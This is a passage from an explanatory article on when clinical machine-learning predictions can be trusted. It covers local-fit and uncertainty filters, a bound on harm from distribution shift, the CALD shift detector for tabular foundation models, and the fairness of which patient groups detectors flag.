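For a model that almost always predicts survival, local accuracy is roughly the share of similar patients who survived. The local-fit test therefore tends to rate predictions for low-risk patients as reliable. Of the 1,424 patients whose predictions it rated reliable, eight (0.6%) died, compared with about 27% of those whose predictions it rated unreliable. The warnings identified where the model failed, but a doctor could have got much the same information from a well-calibrated estimate of the risk of death.

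Nicora and colleagues also rated predictions by the random forest's uncertainty. That method accepted 2,139 predictions, including 129 missed deaths and no correctly predicted deaths. Local fit was the better filter for this model, but a fairer test would use a model that predicts death more often.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

Some differences between populations make predictions worse and others don't, and a short calculation shows how much harm a shift can do. Let e(x) be the probability that the model is wrong about a patient with record x, and suppose it is the same in both populations. When the hospital moves from population p to population q, the model's error rate changes by

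∫ e(x)[q(x) − p(x)] dx.

The model's error rate for patients with record x, e(x), lies between 0 and 1, so its overall error rate can't change by more than the total variation distance between the populations. If the distance between men and women is 0.05 and the model is wrong about 15% of women, it can be wrong about at most 20% of men. A larger rise would mean that men and women with identical records have different outcome rates. Accuracy doesn't always fall much when the distance is large, as the successful transfers of mortality models between eICU and MIMIC-III showed.

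Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tried to detect only the harmful shifts. A PFN, or prior-fitted network, is the kind of tabular foundation model that TabPFN belongs to. Their method, CALD, needs a set of labelled patients from the original population, called the anchor set, and an unlabelled batch of new patients. It briefly retrains the model's final layers to minimise

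L = L_anchor + L_disagree.

The first term rewards correct answers on the anchor set, and the second rewards disagreement with the model's original predictions for the new batch. If the new patients resemble the old ones, the two goals conflict and L_anchor stays high. If the new patients are different, the model can change its predictions for them without making its answers on the anchor set worse, so L_anchor ends up lower. CALD raises an alarm when L_anchor falls below the 5th percentile of values obtained with batches from the original population.

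Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD and 15 other detectors on 14 datasets, in batches of 128 records. On data about adults' incomes, the shift made the model 9.4 percentage points more accurate. Twelve of the 15 other detectors still raised an alarm on every batch, and CALD raised none. On data from diabetes patients, where the model predicted hospital readmission, accuracy also rose, by 2.3 points, but CALD raised an alarm on at least 92% of batches. On heart disease data, accuracy fell by 15.6 points, and CALD flagged 71% of batches while a nearest-neighbour detector flagged 99%.

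Overall, CALD was thus better than most rivals at ignoring harmless shifts, but not on the diabetes data. Nguyen and colleagues tuned its learning rate on each dataset using known OOD data, which a hospital wouldn't have, although a fixed rate gave similar average results. They also prove that a detector based only on features can't perfectly distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. The harm depends on how many more patients have the kinds of records that the model gets wrong, and the hospital can't know which kinds those are without outcomes. Like other batch tests, CALD can't single out individual patients.

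The type of shift also affects how much accuracy a model loses. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared nine such models on three tables and reported AUROC losses of 0.3 to 6.0 points. Losses were largest for predicting high blood lead in children, with families split by poverty, and smallest for predicting whether Americans vote, with models trained on other regions and tested on the South. Their charts are inconsistent about whether every model lost accuracy, but the losses were mostly modest.

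### Who receives the warnings

Any detector that works will flag patients from a group missing from the training data more often than other patients, and the better it works, the wider that gap becomes. Whether this is fair depends on whether the model's predictions are worse for that group.

Nicora and colleagues applied the density and local-fit tests to the men-only model and rated 56% of women's predictions and 53% of men's unreliable. That difference is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be chance. With the uncertainty method, the shares were 34% and 30%. Both methods flagged women's predictions slightly more often, but they flagged many of the men's too. The published counts of right and wrong predictions combine the sexes, so they don't show whether women's predictions were more often flagged by mistake.

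A stronger detector could create a larger imbalance. In the benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, the flow reached an AUROC of 61.1% when Caucasian patients were the in-distribution group. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of Caucasian patients would flag about 11% of the others. Yet the models that Ulmer and colleagues trained without Black patients ranked those patients by risk as well as they ranked other patients. If the predicted risks were also accurate, the extra warnings would mostly discourage doctors from using good predictions for Black patients. If the risks were too high or too low, some of the warnings would be justified. AUROC measures only ranking, so it can't distinguish between these cases.

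A detector can flag a sicker group more often than a healthier one even when both resemble the training population equally. Suppose it flags 30% of the patients who will die and 5% of those who will survive. It would flag 8.8% of a group with 15% mortality, such as very old patients, and 6.3% of a group with 5% mortality. The older patients would lose more predictions only because more of them die.

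To check for this, a hospital could measure how many patients in each group the detector flags, and how often predictions are wrong for flagged and unflagged patients. Counting flags requires only the patients' records and could start on the first day. Calculating the error rates also requires outcomes, and collecting enough of them could take years when the outcome is rare and the group is small.
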